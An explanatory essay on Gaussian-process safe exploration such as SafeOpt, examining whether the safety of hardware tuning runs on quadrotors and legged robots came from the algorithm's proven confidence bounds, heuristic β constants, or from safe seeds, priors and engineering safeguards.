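# How much of the safety in hardware safe-exploration experiments came from safe seeds, priors and engineering

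## How Gaussian-process safe exploration works and what its guarantee assumes

Safe exploration is learning by trial on a real system while avoiding trials that break a safety constraint. It is needed when a machine has settings that nobody can work out exactly in advance, such as the gains of a flight controller or the electrode pattern of a spinal implant. A simulator gets the settings roughly right, but the final tuning has to be done on the machine itself, where a bad guess can wreck it. Since 2015, researchers have handed some of this tuning to algorithms built on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of an unknown function that give a predicted value and an uncertainty at every input, tried or untried. The algorithms run only the trials that the model classifies as safe. Papers about them usually present a theorem that guarantees safety with high probability, along with hardware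 runs that had few or no accidents. Whether the theorem explains those results depends on its assumptions.

### Two gains on a quadrotor

The first robot in this line of work was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor helicopter. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes tuning its controller. The goal was for the drone to move one metre along one axis and settle there within five seconds. The controller computes the desired tilt as u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ, where x is the drone's position, r is the target, ẋ is the velocity, and k₁ and k₂ are the gains to be tuned. After each flight, a formula computes a single performance score from the recorded trajectory, penalising distance from the target, speed, tilt and control effort.

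The team did not know how the gains determined the score. The drone runs its own proprietary controller beneath theirs, with unknown time delays, so they had no accurate model from which to compute good gains and had to test them in flight. They started from the pair (−0.4, −0.4), which flew badly but stably, and searched a grid of 10,000 pairs between −0.6 and 0.1. Some of those pairs would crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses a Gaussian process to search for the best parameters in few trials and does not account for safety, would have started at (0.1, 0.1), an unstable controller.

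### Predicting untried settings

A Gaussian process treats the scores at all settings as random variables with a joint Gaussian distribution. Before the first trial, every setting typically has the same predicted value, the prior mean, and the same prior standard deviation. The kernel determines how strongly the scores at two settings are related. For most kernels the relation weakens with distance, and the lengthscale sets how quickly. One common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(r) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between settings, ℓ is the lengthscale and the prior variance is 1. It gives a correlation of 0.88 between settings half a lengthscale apart, 0.61 at one lengthscale and 0.14 at two. The drone team set their lengthscales to 0.05 because they thought that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance a great deal.

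After some trials, the prediction and its variance at a setting a are

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹z

σ²(a) = k(a,a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(a)

Here z lists the measured scores relative to the prior mean, and λ is the measurement noise variance. K contains the kernel values between each pair of tried settings, and k(a) contains those between a and each tried setting. The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores. Far from all tried settings, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the uncertainty returns to its prior size.

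The second formula does not contain the measured scores z, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the trials took place. A surprising result moves the prediction but does not widen the error band. If the chosen lengthscale is too long, the model is therefore overconfident and stays that way until somebody changes the kernel.

### The SafeOpt loop

Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best parameters with a Gaussian process while trying only parameters that the model predicts to be safe. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, comes from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, who tested it on synthetic functions, film ratings and recordings of spinal stimulation in rats. In the form that the drone team used, it runs like this:

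1. The engineer supplies a safe seed, a setting known to be safe before learning starts, along with a threshold h that the score must not fall below. The machine runs the seed and records its score.
2. The algorithm updates the Gaussian process and computes two bounds for every setting on the grid, a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ. The confidence multiplier β is the number of predicted standard deviations that separates each bound from the prediction.
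3. Every setting whose lower bound is at least h goes into the safe set, the collection of settings that the algorithm currently classes as safe to try.
4. Within the safe set the algorithm marks potential maximizers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so that they might still turn out to be the best setting. It also marks potential expanders. A setting is an expander if a trial there, returning a score as good as its upper bound, would bring at least one new setting into the safe set.
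5. Of all the maximizers and expanders, the next trial goes to the one with the widest gap between its bounds. The machine runs it, and the loop returns to step 2 until the gaps are small enough or the user stops it.

The original algorithm instead built the safe set using a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting entered the safe set if some setting already inside had a lower bound that stayed above h after subtracting L times the distance between them. Sui and colleagues remarked that in practice the confidence bounds alone could determine the safe set. The drone team used only the confidence bounds because L is one more number to guess, and their version became the popular one in robotics.

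### How far the first step can go

With a single noiseless measurement the algebra is short enough to follow by hand. Measure scores in prior standard deviations, put the prior mean at the threshold, and let the seed score y above it. At distance r from the seed the prediction is y·k(r) and the predicted standard deviation is √(1 − k(r)²). The lower bound clears the threshold when

y·k(r) − β√(1 − k(r)²) ≥ 0, which is the same as k(r) ≥ β/√(y² + β²).

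For the squared-exponential kernel this means r ≤ ℓ√(ln(1 + y²/β²)), or roughly ℓ·y/β once β is a few times larger than y.

If the seed is one prior standard deviation above the threshold (y = 1), the first new trial can be up to 0.47 lengthscales away at β = 2, 0.25 at β = 4 and 0.08 at β = 13. With a better seed, y = 2, the limit at β = 2 rises to 0.83. A seed exactly at the threshold allows no step. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that if the threshold equals the starting controller's performance, the algorithm cannot class any neighbour as safe. Under the rougher Matérn kernel they used, with smoothness parameter 3/2, the limit for y = 1 and β = 2 drops from 0.47 to about 0.32.

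Measurement noise restricts exploration further. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the prior, one reading of y = 1 gives the seed a lower bound of 0.8 − 2 × 0.45, which is slightly below zero. The seed then fails the model's safety test even though the engineer declared it safe. Some versions of the algorithm therefore keep the seed in the safe set regardless of its bound. A second identical reading raises the bound to 0.22 and allows a first step of 0.29 lengthscales.

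The length of the first step therefore depends on the seed's margin above the threshold, the lengthscale ℓ and β. In physical units, it is about the margin divided by β·s/ℓ, where s is the prior standard deviation of the score. Like L in the original algorithm, β·s/ℓ is the steepest drop in score that the algorithm allows for. People set all of these quantities before the algorithm runs, either directly or through their choice of seed and threshold.

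### The theorem

SafeOpt's formal guarantee is a theorem that depends on a tolerable failure probability δ, which the user picks. If the theorem's assumptions hold and β follows a prescribed formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ every trial in the run meets the safety threshold. Under the same conditions, after a finite number of trials the algorithm identifies a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach from the seed. It reaches settings through a chain of steps, each certified from the last, so it will not explore a better region that lies across a strip of unsafe settings.

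*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended the theorem to several constraints separate from the performance score, such as a limit on how fast the drone may rotate. It also proved that the safety guarantee holds without a Lipschitz constant, although it is then hard to prove that the method finds the best reachable setting.

The safety argument itself takes two lines. If the true function never leaves the band μ ± βσ, at any setting and at any point in the run, then a setting whose lower bound clears the threshold is safe. The algorithm tries only such settings and the seed, so every trial is safe. All the difficulty sits in the choice of β. It is tempting to read two standard deviations as 95% confidence, but that reading supposes that nature drew the function at random from the Gaussian process. A drone has one fixed performance function,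 and the theorem has to cover it whatever it looks like, within limits. A modern formula that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

R bounds the size of the measurement noise, and the determinant grows as trials accumulate. B is a bound on the function's RKHS norm.

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the space of functions that a kernel generates, and its norm measures how large and irregular a function is relative to that kernel. Sharp changes over short distances require a large norm. For example, when two settings are 0.14 lengthscales apart, the squared-exponential kernel equals 0.99. A function with the value +1 at both settings can have a norm of about 1, but a function that is +1 at one and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least √(2/(1 − 0.99)), about 14. If the same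 drop is spread over a full lengthscale, the minimum norm falls to 2.3.

If the seed is at the +1 and the −1 is a crash, the algorithm with β = 2 would admit settings up to 0.47 lengthscales away, well past the cliff. With β = 14, the multiplier required by the norm, it admits settings only up to 0.07 lengthscales away, just short of where the lowest-norm function through those two values crosses the threshold. The theorem's guarantee holds for the drone here only because someone knew how steep the cliff might be and set B accordingly.

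Realistic values of B give multipliers well above the 2 that the drone team used in flight. With B = 10, a 1% failure probability and R² equal to λ, the formula gives a β of about 13 before any data arrive, and β rises from there. The 2015 paper, which defines β as the square of the multiplier, has a formula that gives a multiplier above 170 on the first trial at the same failure probability, even if the term for the kernel's complexity is only 1.

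### What the theorem needs, and from whom

| Input | What has to be true | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | At least one setting really does meet every constraint | The engineer, from a simulator or domain knowledge |
| Kernel and lengthscale | The true function belongs to the space that the kernel generates | The engineer, before the first trial |
| RKHS norm bound B | The true function's norm does not exceed B | In principle the engineer, who has no reliable way to find it |
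| Noise bound R | Measurement errors average out to zero and large ones are rare | The engineer, from knowledge of the sensors and disturbances |
| Lipschitz constant L (original SafeOpt only) | The function never changes faster than L per unit of distance | The engineer, from physics or simulation |
| Constraint function and threshold | Staying above the threshold keeps the machine from harm | The engineer |

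The last row needs a qualification. The theorem guarantees only that whatever function the engineer writes down stays above the threshold. The engineer must separately assume that a good score means an undamaged drone. Berkenkamp and colleagues saw this assumption fail when they constrained only tracking error and the search continued until a serious crash. The theorem also assumes that the function stays the same from trial to trial, unless the model explicitly includes whatever changes, such as a draining battery.

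Most of the rows are ordinary engineering. People who work with a machine generally have a working controller and some idea of how noisy the sensors are. The kernel is harder to specify because it describes an unknown function. Berkenkamp and colleagues set its parameters by intuition before the experiments, because fitting them to data the algorithm is collecting can produce confidence bands that exclude the true function. They recommend erring towards short lengthscales, which require more trials but don't reduce safety.

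There is no similar rule of thumb for choosing the norm bound B. On a finite grid the norm is finite for many standard kernels, so a valid B exists, but it is hard to find a number for it. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy with heavy penalties on high frequencies. They found none that lets an engineer turn knowledge of a machine into an upper bound. If the guess is too high, the safe set may never grow beyond the seed, and a guess that is too low is dangerous. On a simulated function with a norm of 10, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with the correct norm and saw no violations. When they misstated the norm as 2.5 and kept the permitted failure rate at 1%, 1,338 of 10,000 runs broke the constraint.

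Data from the machine do not provide the needed upper bound on the norm either, because a finite set of measurements yields only a lower bound, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. In the two-setting example, a noiseless reading of +1 at the seed shows that the norm is at least 1, but not whether the function drops sharply at the other setting. Their method extrapolates from how the estimate grows as the measurements become denser, and it is the first such method with a rigorous basis. But it needs noise-free and safe access to the function. That requirement is reasonable for software but circular for a drone that might crash while the measurements are being taken.

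Similar constants in much of learning theory matter only to the proof, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that the running algorithm needs B. It computes its safe set from β, which contains B, so it needs a number for B before it can pick its first trial. In practice, people skip B and set β directly. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that most applications use a constant β, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

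Newer theory has mostly relaxed the assumptions in other rows of the table. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) drops the separate Lipschitz constant and derives continuity from the norm, which makes the guarantee depend even more on B. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known. The main exception is a Lipschitz-only algorithm from Fiedler and colleagues. It allows a setting if the latest measurement, minus the largest possible noise and L times the distance, is still above the threshold. Safety then holds with certainty and doesn't depend on the Gaussian process, which is used only to choose informative trials. The engineer has to justify L instead of B, but L bounds a slope, which a control engineer can reason about from physics or estimate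 in a simulator.

### Methods that learn the dynamics

SafeOpt treats the machine as a black box that maps gains to a score. A second family of methods learns the dynamics, meaning how the machine's next state depends on its present state and action. The Gaussian process usually models the error of an approximate physical model. Its predictions can be used to plan actions that keep every plausible trajectory within the limits, or to filter another controller's actions, replacing any action with a safer one unless the predictions rule out a violation. Safety here applies at each instant rather than once per trial, but the assumptions are similar to SafeOpt's. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a prior model, a kernel, Gaussian noise, a safe initialization and a known RKHS norm bound on the prior model's error. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*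 (2025), which uses the model's uncertainty to help decide when to collect more data, also assumes a known norm bound for each component of the dynamics. These methods can learn from less data because they use more structure, but Stenger and colleagues caution that model-based methods depend strongly on the learned model matching the real dynamics, which is hard to achieve.

### What surrounds the theorem in an experiment

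The safety of a hardware experiment can also depend on factors that the proof omits or merely assumes. The seed is the clearest example. The theorem requires the seed only to be safe, but a seed in the middle of a wide region of harmless settings makes any search around it safe, whatever the algorithm. The controller's structure also matters. According to Stenger and colleagues, controller tuning typically leaves fewer than ten free parameters inside a design already known from control theory to suit the task. In the drone experiment, separate controllers stabilized the other directions and the heading throughout, so the two gains being tuned were only a small part of what kept the drone in the air.

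A physics-based prior is knowledge from equations of motion or a simulator that is built into the controller or the learning model before any trial. It may supply the seed, the lengthscale, or an approximate model whose errors a Gaussian process then learns. The safety threshold is the limit set on a measured quantity. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and real damage, and engineers can make it large. For example, a drone required to stay two metres from a wall can come a metre too close without being damaged.

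Other protections act during the trial. A trusted backup controller takes over when a trial approaches an unsafe state. An emergency stop cuts the power or halts the motion, automatically or when someone presses a button. Human supervisors watch the machine and end a trial that looks wrong. Stenger and colleagues list aborts by operators and by automatic safety functions among the ordinary reasons a tuning experiment fails to finish.

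What a count of failures means depends on the constraint and its safety margin. A violation is a trial that breaks a stated constraint, whether or not anything is damaged. A robot can violate a constraint that has a wide safety margin and be undamaged, but it can also hit the floor in a trial recorded as safe if the constraint was badly chosen.

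## Three explanations of the safe hardware runs

There are three common explanations for why a drone or a walking robot comes through a learning run undamaged. The first is that the algorithm steered the machine away from dangerous settings. The second is that the safety theorem did not apply to the run, so the safety must have come from somewhere else. The third is that the theorem is a conditional statement whose conditions the engineers made true, in which case theory and engineering would not be competing explanations. The people behind these accounts work together. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents the field as joining flexible machine learning to the structure and theory of control, and its team includes a co-author of the drone experiments and a co-author of the main critique.

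### The algorithm avoided the dangerous settings

The experimental papers attribute the safe runs to the algorithm. Berkenkamp and colleagues concluded from their 2015 drone flights that SafeOpt can tune a controller automatically without risking an expensive failure. None of their thirty trials scored below the threshold, even though they deliberately left gains in the search grid that were certain to crash the drone. They note that in practice one would exclude such gains. Lowering the seed's gains also made the drone unstable, so the algorithm had to get from a poor controller to a good one with unstable controllers on both sides.

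In their comparison, ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun at the unstable corner (0.1, 0.1), because it evaluates the point with the highest upper bound. That corner is ten lengthscales from the seed in each gain, so the model still predicted a score of zero there, with its full prior uncertainty. SafeOpt could not evaluate that corner because the safety threshold was also zero, which put the lower bound there β prior standard deviations below the threshold.

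SafeOpt would have excluded the corner at any positive β, whether 0.1, 2 or 13. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using a lower bound, but almost no evidence about whether it has to be the one in the theorem. It also relies on a prediction of what the other algorithm would have done, since the team did not report running it on the drone.

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) make the same kind of claim for a four-legged robot, which violated no constraints while the algorithm tuned its gains for two gaits. They used GoSafeOpt, a relative of SafeOpt that also tries settings outside the safe set and switches to a backup controller when the robot gets close to a limit. They credit the method with the lack of violations, and their claim is strongest as a claim that the search procedure works. They also write that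 in real applications it is often uncertain whether all the theorem's prerequisites hold, and that a badly chosen parameter can make exploration outside the safe set unsafe.

### The guarantee had lapsed

Fiedler and colleagues reported in 2024 that, as far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and related algorithms had replaced the theorem's formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. They wrote that this "invalidates all theoretical safety guarantees". Writing later for control engineers, they argued that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on the norm bound B.

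A team can tune β like any other parameter where a crash only wastes an experiment, because it can adjust β after a few crashes. But SafeOpt is meant for settings where a crash destroys the robot or harms a patient. Fiedler and colleagues point out that no tuning phase is possible in those settings and the very first run has to be safe.

Fiedler and colleagues show that the guarantee was lost, but not what kept the machines safe. They do not credit seeds, priors or emergency stops. They accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic, and they cite the reported successes of SafeOpt-type algorithms as evidence. Crediting the seeds, priors and engineering takes a further inference, roughly that they must have made the runs safe because the theorem did not. This overlooks the search rule, which was still running at β = 2 and rejecting settings, and could have helped keep the machines safe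 even without the guarantee.

The inference has some support from simulation, where more than a quarter of runs with β = 2 broke the constraint. If hardware runs at similar values of β almost never did, the hardware problems were probably easier than the simulated one, and the engineers may have made them easier through their choice of seed, search range and threshold. However, the simulated function was randomly generated and did not model any robot, which weakens the comparison.

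Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, explicitly attributes the safety of some published demonstrations of a neighbouring method, control barrier functions, to the underlying physics. These are functions of a robot's state that stay non-negative while the robot is safe, and the controller must keep them from falling too fast. The theorem behind them assumes that the motors are always strong enough to do this. For example, a robot that approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared has a stopping distance of v²/2u, where v is the speed and u the braking limit, so the assumption fails if the wall is less than 2 metres away. Kim argues that some published work presents the theory for machines with inertia, like this one, but demonstrates it on robots modelled as if they could stop at once, such as an arm that follows velocity commands.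 A simple geometric limit would have prevented collisions in those demonstrations.

That diagnosis does not directly apply to a quadrotor, which falls when its motors stop. But it indicates that anyone defending the engineering explanation needs a reason to think the machine would have been safe under a much cruder method.

Two other recent papers also suggest that some of the safety came from outside the proofs. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) assumes an accurate model of the robot and leaves disturbances out of its analysis, but its hardware runs used extra margins as a buffer. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with humanoid and aerial robots in which some assumptions did not hold, including one on the number of trial runs and one on the size of each learning step. The robots were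 still safer than the guarantees promised. The guarantees cannot explain this extra safety, but worst-case proofs often understate how safe a mechanism is, even when it works well, so the extra safety could have come from the algorithm as easily as from the engineering.

### The engineers made the premises true

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a proof shows a model has some property, and that assumptions connect the model to the machine and its surroundings. If the proof is right and the assumptions are true, the real machine has the property too. If an assumption fails, the guarantee can't be trusted. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Just over half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned the model, and many of the safety guarantees held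 only from declared starting conditions.

On this account, the safe seed and the prior make the premises of SafeOpt's theorem true, so crediting them for the safety of the runs is compatible with crediting the theorem. An engineer who supplies a stable controller, a cautious lengthscale and a realistic noise figure is supplying part of the safety argument.

The practical advice in the 2021 extension of SafeOpt tends to support this explanation. Besides a cautious kernel, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm can stop and ask an expert if the machine meets new conditions for which the model has identified no safe setting. When a drone crashed under a constraint that didn't capture the hazard, they added a constraint and kept the algorithm. They also allow a constant β, which they say roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial instead of over the whole run.

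This explanation is weakest on the constant β. If β did not meet the theorem's requirement, the theorem cannot explain the safe outcome, however carefully the engineers chose everything else. That would not mean a crash was likely, only that the theorem did not apply. Defenders of this explanation need either a weaker theorem that covers the experiments as they were run or better justification for the theorem's inputs.

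Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate one of the inputs, the norm, from data, with a statistical guarantee for the estimate. They tested their algorithm on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. Measurements alone cannot put an upper bound on the norm, so any such method needs a further assumption, which someone also has to justify.

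### Why the credit does not divide into percentages

The safety of these runs can't be split into percentages, say 70% engineering and 30% algorithm, even with complete reporting. Poor reporting adds to the difficulty. Li and colleagues describe an "attribution gap" in work on systems with neural networks, where readers cannot tell whether the network's properties had anything to do with a guarantee holding or failing.

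For example, a machine might have one dial that runs from 0 to 10 and crash at any setting below 4. The engineer chooses a safe start at 7, and the algorithm follows a cautious rule, moving in small steps and turning back when the score nears the threshold. Together they keep the run safe. If the engineer didn't choose a safe start, the machine might begin at 2 and crash on the first trial. Without the cautious rule, the search would jump from 7 to 0, the setting it knows least about, and crash on the second. Removing either the safe start or the cautious rule loses all of the safety, so crediting each with the safety lost in its absence gives each 100% of the credit, for a total of 200%.

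Adding the ingredients one at a time doesn't show how to divide the credit between them, because the first achieves nothing alone and the second then appears to achieve everything. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders and gives each ingredient half the credit. It gives the same split for any two ingredients that are both necessary and jointly sufficient, so it doesn't show how much either one had to do.

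If the engineer also fits a mechanical stop that keeps the dial between 4 and 10, the run stays safe without the safe start, the cautious rule or the stop, because any two of them are enough. When they are removed one at a time, each now appears to contribute nothing, although removing all three would bring back the crash. A hardware experiment can easily have some ingredients that are jointly necessary and others that duplicate each other's protection.

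We can answer the narrower question of how often the machine breaks a constraint with and without a given ingredient, holding everything else fixed. The answer depends on what else is present. In the dial example, the cautious rule prevents violations if there is no stop, but has no effect if there is one.

### Proof, cause and removal

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: what anyone had proved about a run, what caused its safe outcome, and what would have failed without a given ingredient.

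Nobody had proved that the whole run of 2015 drone flights would be safe with a stated probability, because the team set β to 2 without deriving it from a norm bound. The causes of the safe outcome included a stable seed, separate controllers for the other directions, and a search rule that kept rejecting settings whose lower bounds were too low. The comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimization convincingly shows what happens without the search rule, but the 2015 paper has no matching test for the lengthscale or the choice of threshold.

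The theorem fits poorly into the removal question, because deleting the proof from the paper would not change how the drone flew. The theorem's influence came earlier, through the design. SafeOpt bases its search on confidence bounds that a proof could use, and the drone team kept that form when they replaced the formula with a constant. The theory can therefore deserve credit for good design even in runs that its guarantee did not cover.

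### Where the explanations part

Papers often report their β, so readers can usually check whether an experiment used valid bounds. A run whose β came from the formula and a defensible norm bound would directly support the conditional account. A run at β = 2 undermines that account, but the algorithm could still be what kept the run safe.

That claim depends more on how much the inputs had already ruled out, since an absence of failures is evidence for the algorithm only if it could have chosen unsafe settings. The drone grid is useful because it included settings that were certain to cause a crash. Removing known bad settings from the range is sensible and makes an experiment safer, but it also makes the experiment less informative.

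Neither the algorithm nor the theorem can explain why a robot was undamaged unless the constraint captures the hazard. If a robot stays within a limit that has little to do with what could break it, something else must have kept it intact, perhaps a sturdy frame or a benign task.

Interventions during trials are harder to attribute. If a supervisor ends a trial because a setting classed as safe is about to cause damage, the supervisor deserves the credit. In GoSafeOpt, however, the backup is part of the algorithm, and the theorem covers its use. The backups are controllers already classed as safe, and the first is the starting controller that the engineer tuned by hand. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether to credit the algorithm or the engineering for the same rescue.

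Counts of failure-free trials are the weakest evidence for telling the three explanations apart, because we would expect few failures on a well-prepared machine under all three. Kim says a typical robot demonstration has between ten and a hundred trials, and adds that even a million successes would not prove the next trial safe. To distinguish the explanations, experimenters would have to change one factor while holding the others fixed, and run enough trials to see a difference in the failure rate.

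## Whether the proven confidence bounds were running on the robots

Almost none of the robots in the published experiments ran the proven confidence bounds. The algorithms computed bounds of the right form, μ ± βσ, but with a β chosen by rule of thumb. It is fairly easy to calculate how far those values fell short of valid ones, but harder to establish whether the shortfall ever put a robot at risk. Attempts to fix it have mostly replaced the guess for β with a guess for another number.

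### The two terms of a valid β

A valid β adds a norm term to a noise term:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

B is the bound on the RKHS norm, R is the bound on the noise, and λ is the noise variance the engineer enters into the model. The norm term allows for a function that bends more sharply than the measurements show, and the noise term allows for measurements that are misleading by chance.

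The equation Fiedler and colleagues recommend has 2 ln det where this one has ln det. Their next lines of algebra have ln det, as does the version Tokmak and colleagues used in 2025, so the extra factor of 2 is probably a slip. It doesn't harm safety, because a larger β only widens the bands, but it somewhat reduces exploration. After ten widely spaced trials, with a noise standard deviation one tenth of the prior's, R² = λ and δ = 0.01, the noise term is 7.4 with ln det and 10.1 with 2 ln det.

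The formula follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, three years before SafeOpt. The SafeOpt papers relied on other bounds, which contain either large constants or the maximum information gain, the most that any set of trials of a given size could reveal about the function. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that these bounds were so loose or so hard to compute that teams used constants in their place. A team in 2015 could have computed the noise term from the thesis but would still have lacked a value for B.

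### Constants of 2, 3 and 4

Fiedler and colleagues traced the constants that teams used instead. The drone team used 2, as did Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause in a 2016 method for exploring an environment state by state. Helwa, Heins and Schoellig used 3 for a tracking controller in 2019. Baumann and colleagues also used 3 for GoSafe in 2021, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4 for its successor, GoSafeOpt. Sui and colleagues did not report the exact settings of their original SafeOpt experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that those experiments also used some rule of thumb.

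Solving the formula for δ gives the failure probability that each constant could certify. Suppose the engineer has set the noise scale correctly, so that λ = R². The determinant is never below 1, so the noise term is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.01 that is 3.03, which exceeds two of the three constants even before adding the norm. A β of 2 equals the minimum noise term at δ = 0.135, so it could not certify a failure probability below 13.5% even if the function had a norm of zero, meaning that it was flat at the prior mean.

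| Constant β | Lowest certifiable failure probability if the norm is 0 | If the norm is 1 | If the norm is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 61% | None |
| 3 | 1.1% | 13.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 13.5% |

These figures apply before any measurement, and each measurement makes them worse. If the noise standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, a single reading at the seed raises the determinant to 101 and multiplies every probability in the table by about 10. β = 2 then gives no guarantee, even before SafeOpt chooses its first new setting.

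One way around this is to enter twice the true noise standard deviation, which halves the factor R/√λ. For δ = 0.01, the noise term then starts at 1.5, so β = 2 allows a norm of about 0.5 before the first measurement, which is very little for a function worth optimizing.

At any setting a, |f(a)| is at most the norm times the prior standard deviation, so if a setting's score lies nine prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the norm must be at least 9. In the scaling of the first quadrotor run, a pair of gains that halved the starting controller's cost would have such a score. A valid β for a 1% failure probability would then be at least 12, whereas the run used 2. The team could have lowered the norm by entering a larger prior standard deviation, but that would have widened the confidence bands in the same proportion, making the algorithm about as cautious as the larger β would have.

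Fiedler and colleagues also mention earlier numerical tests in which valid bands were often not much wider than the usual heuristic ones. That can only be true of functions with a small norm. The functions in their own later simulations had a norm of 10, so a valid β for them is above 10 from the start.

### How often the shortfall caused violations in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bands without any search. They generated 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, so for most functions the band must have almost always held or almost always failed. Whether β = 2 is enough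 therefore depends mostly on the function and much less on the noise, so repeating a safe experiment on one machine gives only weak evidence about the next machine.

They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so that a substantial part of the range was unsafe, and drew the seed at random from a safe interval around the best setting. The algorithm received a Lipschitz constant 10% above the true one. They gave the name Real-β-SafeOpt to the version that computes β from the formula, and ran it with the true norm, with a norm four times too small and with a norm twice too large. The published version of Fiedler and colleagues' paper gives these results:

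| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm understated as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm overstated as 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-only algorithm | 0.018% | 0 | 0 |

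The 1,338 violating runs mentioned earlier and the 2,862 at β = 2 come from the worst of the 100 functions. The guarantee should be judged on the worst function because the theorem has to hold for whatever function the machine has. An engineer whose robot had that function would have faced a 13% risk of violation, even though the average violation rate of 0.86% is within the 1% limit.

The average violation rate across the test functions is more relevant to the hardware record than the worst rate, and it is much lower. If ten teams had each tuned one machine with a function drawn from this collection, the chance that all ten finished without a violation would have been about two in three. If every machine had had the worst function, the chance would have been about 3%. A clean record over a handful of experiments at β = 2 is therefore roughly what these simulations predict, and it does not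 show that the robots were easier than the test functions.

### Why a very large norm bound stops exploration

If a team doubts its estimate of the norm and enters a huge one instead, the bands become so wide that no untried setting has a lower bound above the threshold. On the drone's grid, for example, neighbouring gains were about 0.14 lengthscales apart. With the drone team's Matérn kernel and a noiseless measurement, the seed's nearest neighbour enters the safe set only if the seed scores at least 0.23β prior standard deviations above the threshold. That margin is about 0.5 prior standard deviations at β = 2 and 2.8 at β = 12. At β = 12, with a smaller margin, the drone would have kept flying its starting controller.

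Noise makes even the seed harder to certify. If the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's and β is 13, the seed must score 1.3 prior standard deviations above the threshold.

In the simulations, 30% of runs with the true norm and 68% with the doubled norm also never left the seed. Real-β-SafeOpt's perfect safety record therefore came partly from staying at the seed, although the 70% of runs that explored with the true norm were safe too. A finer grid would help with the first steps, but crossing the same distance would then take more trials, and hardware teams usually have only a few dozen.

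### The case for a constant anyway

Berkenkamp and colleagues defended a constant β as a rough limit on the risk of each trial. If the machine's function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, a setting at the edge of the safe set would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe at β = 2. Thirty independent trials at the edge would then have a 50% chance of producing at least one violation, compared with 4% at β = 3 and 0.1% at β = 4. Most real trials are further inside the safe set, so the drone's thirty clean flights are consistent with this account. The argument gives a coherent reason to use a β of 3 or 4. But a 2.3% risk per trial is high for a machine that cannot survive a crash, and the calculation depends on the kernel describing the machine correctly.

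A cautious kernel can also compensate for a low β. Near a tried setting, the steepest drop that the algorithm allows for is proportional to β divided by the lengthscale, so β = 2 with a lengthscale six times too short permits about the same first steps as β = 12 with the right one. This could make a run safe in practice, although it proves nothing unless someone knows the function's norm under the shorter lengthscale. The reverse mistake is dangerous even with a β from the formula. When Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a lengthscale four times too long, around a tenth of runs broke the constraint. (They report 12.57% of all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.)

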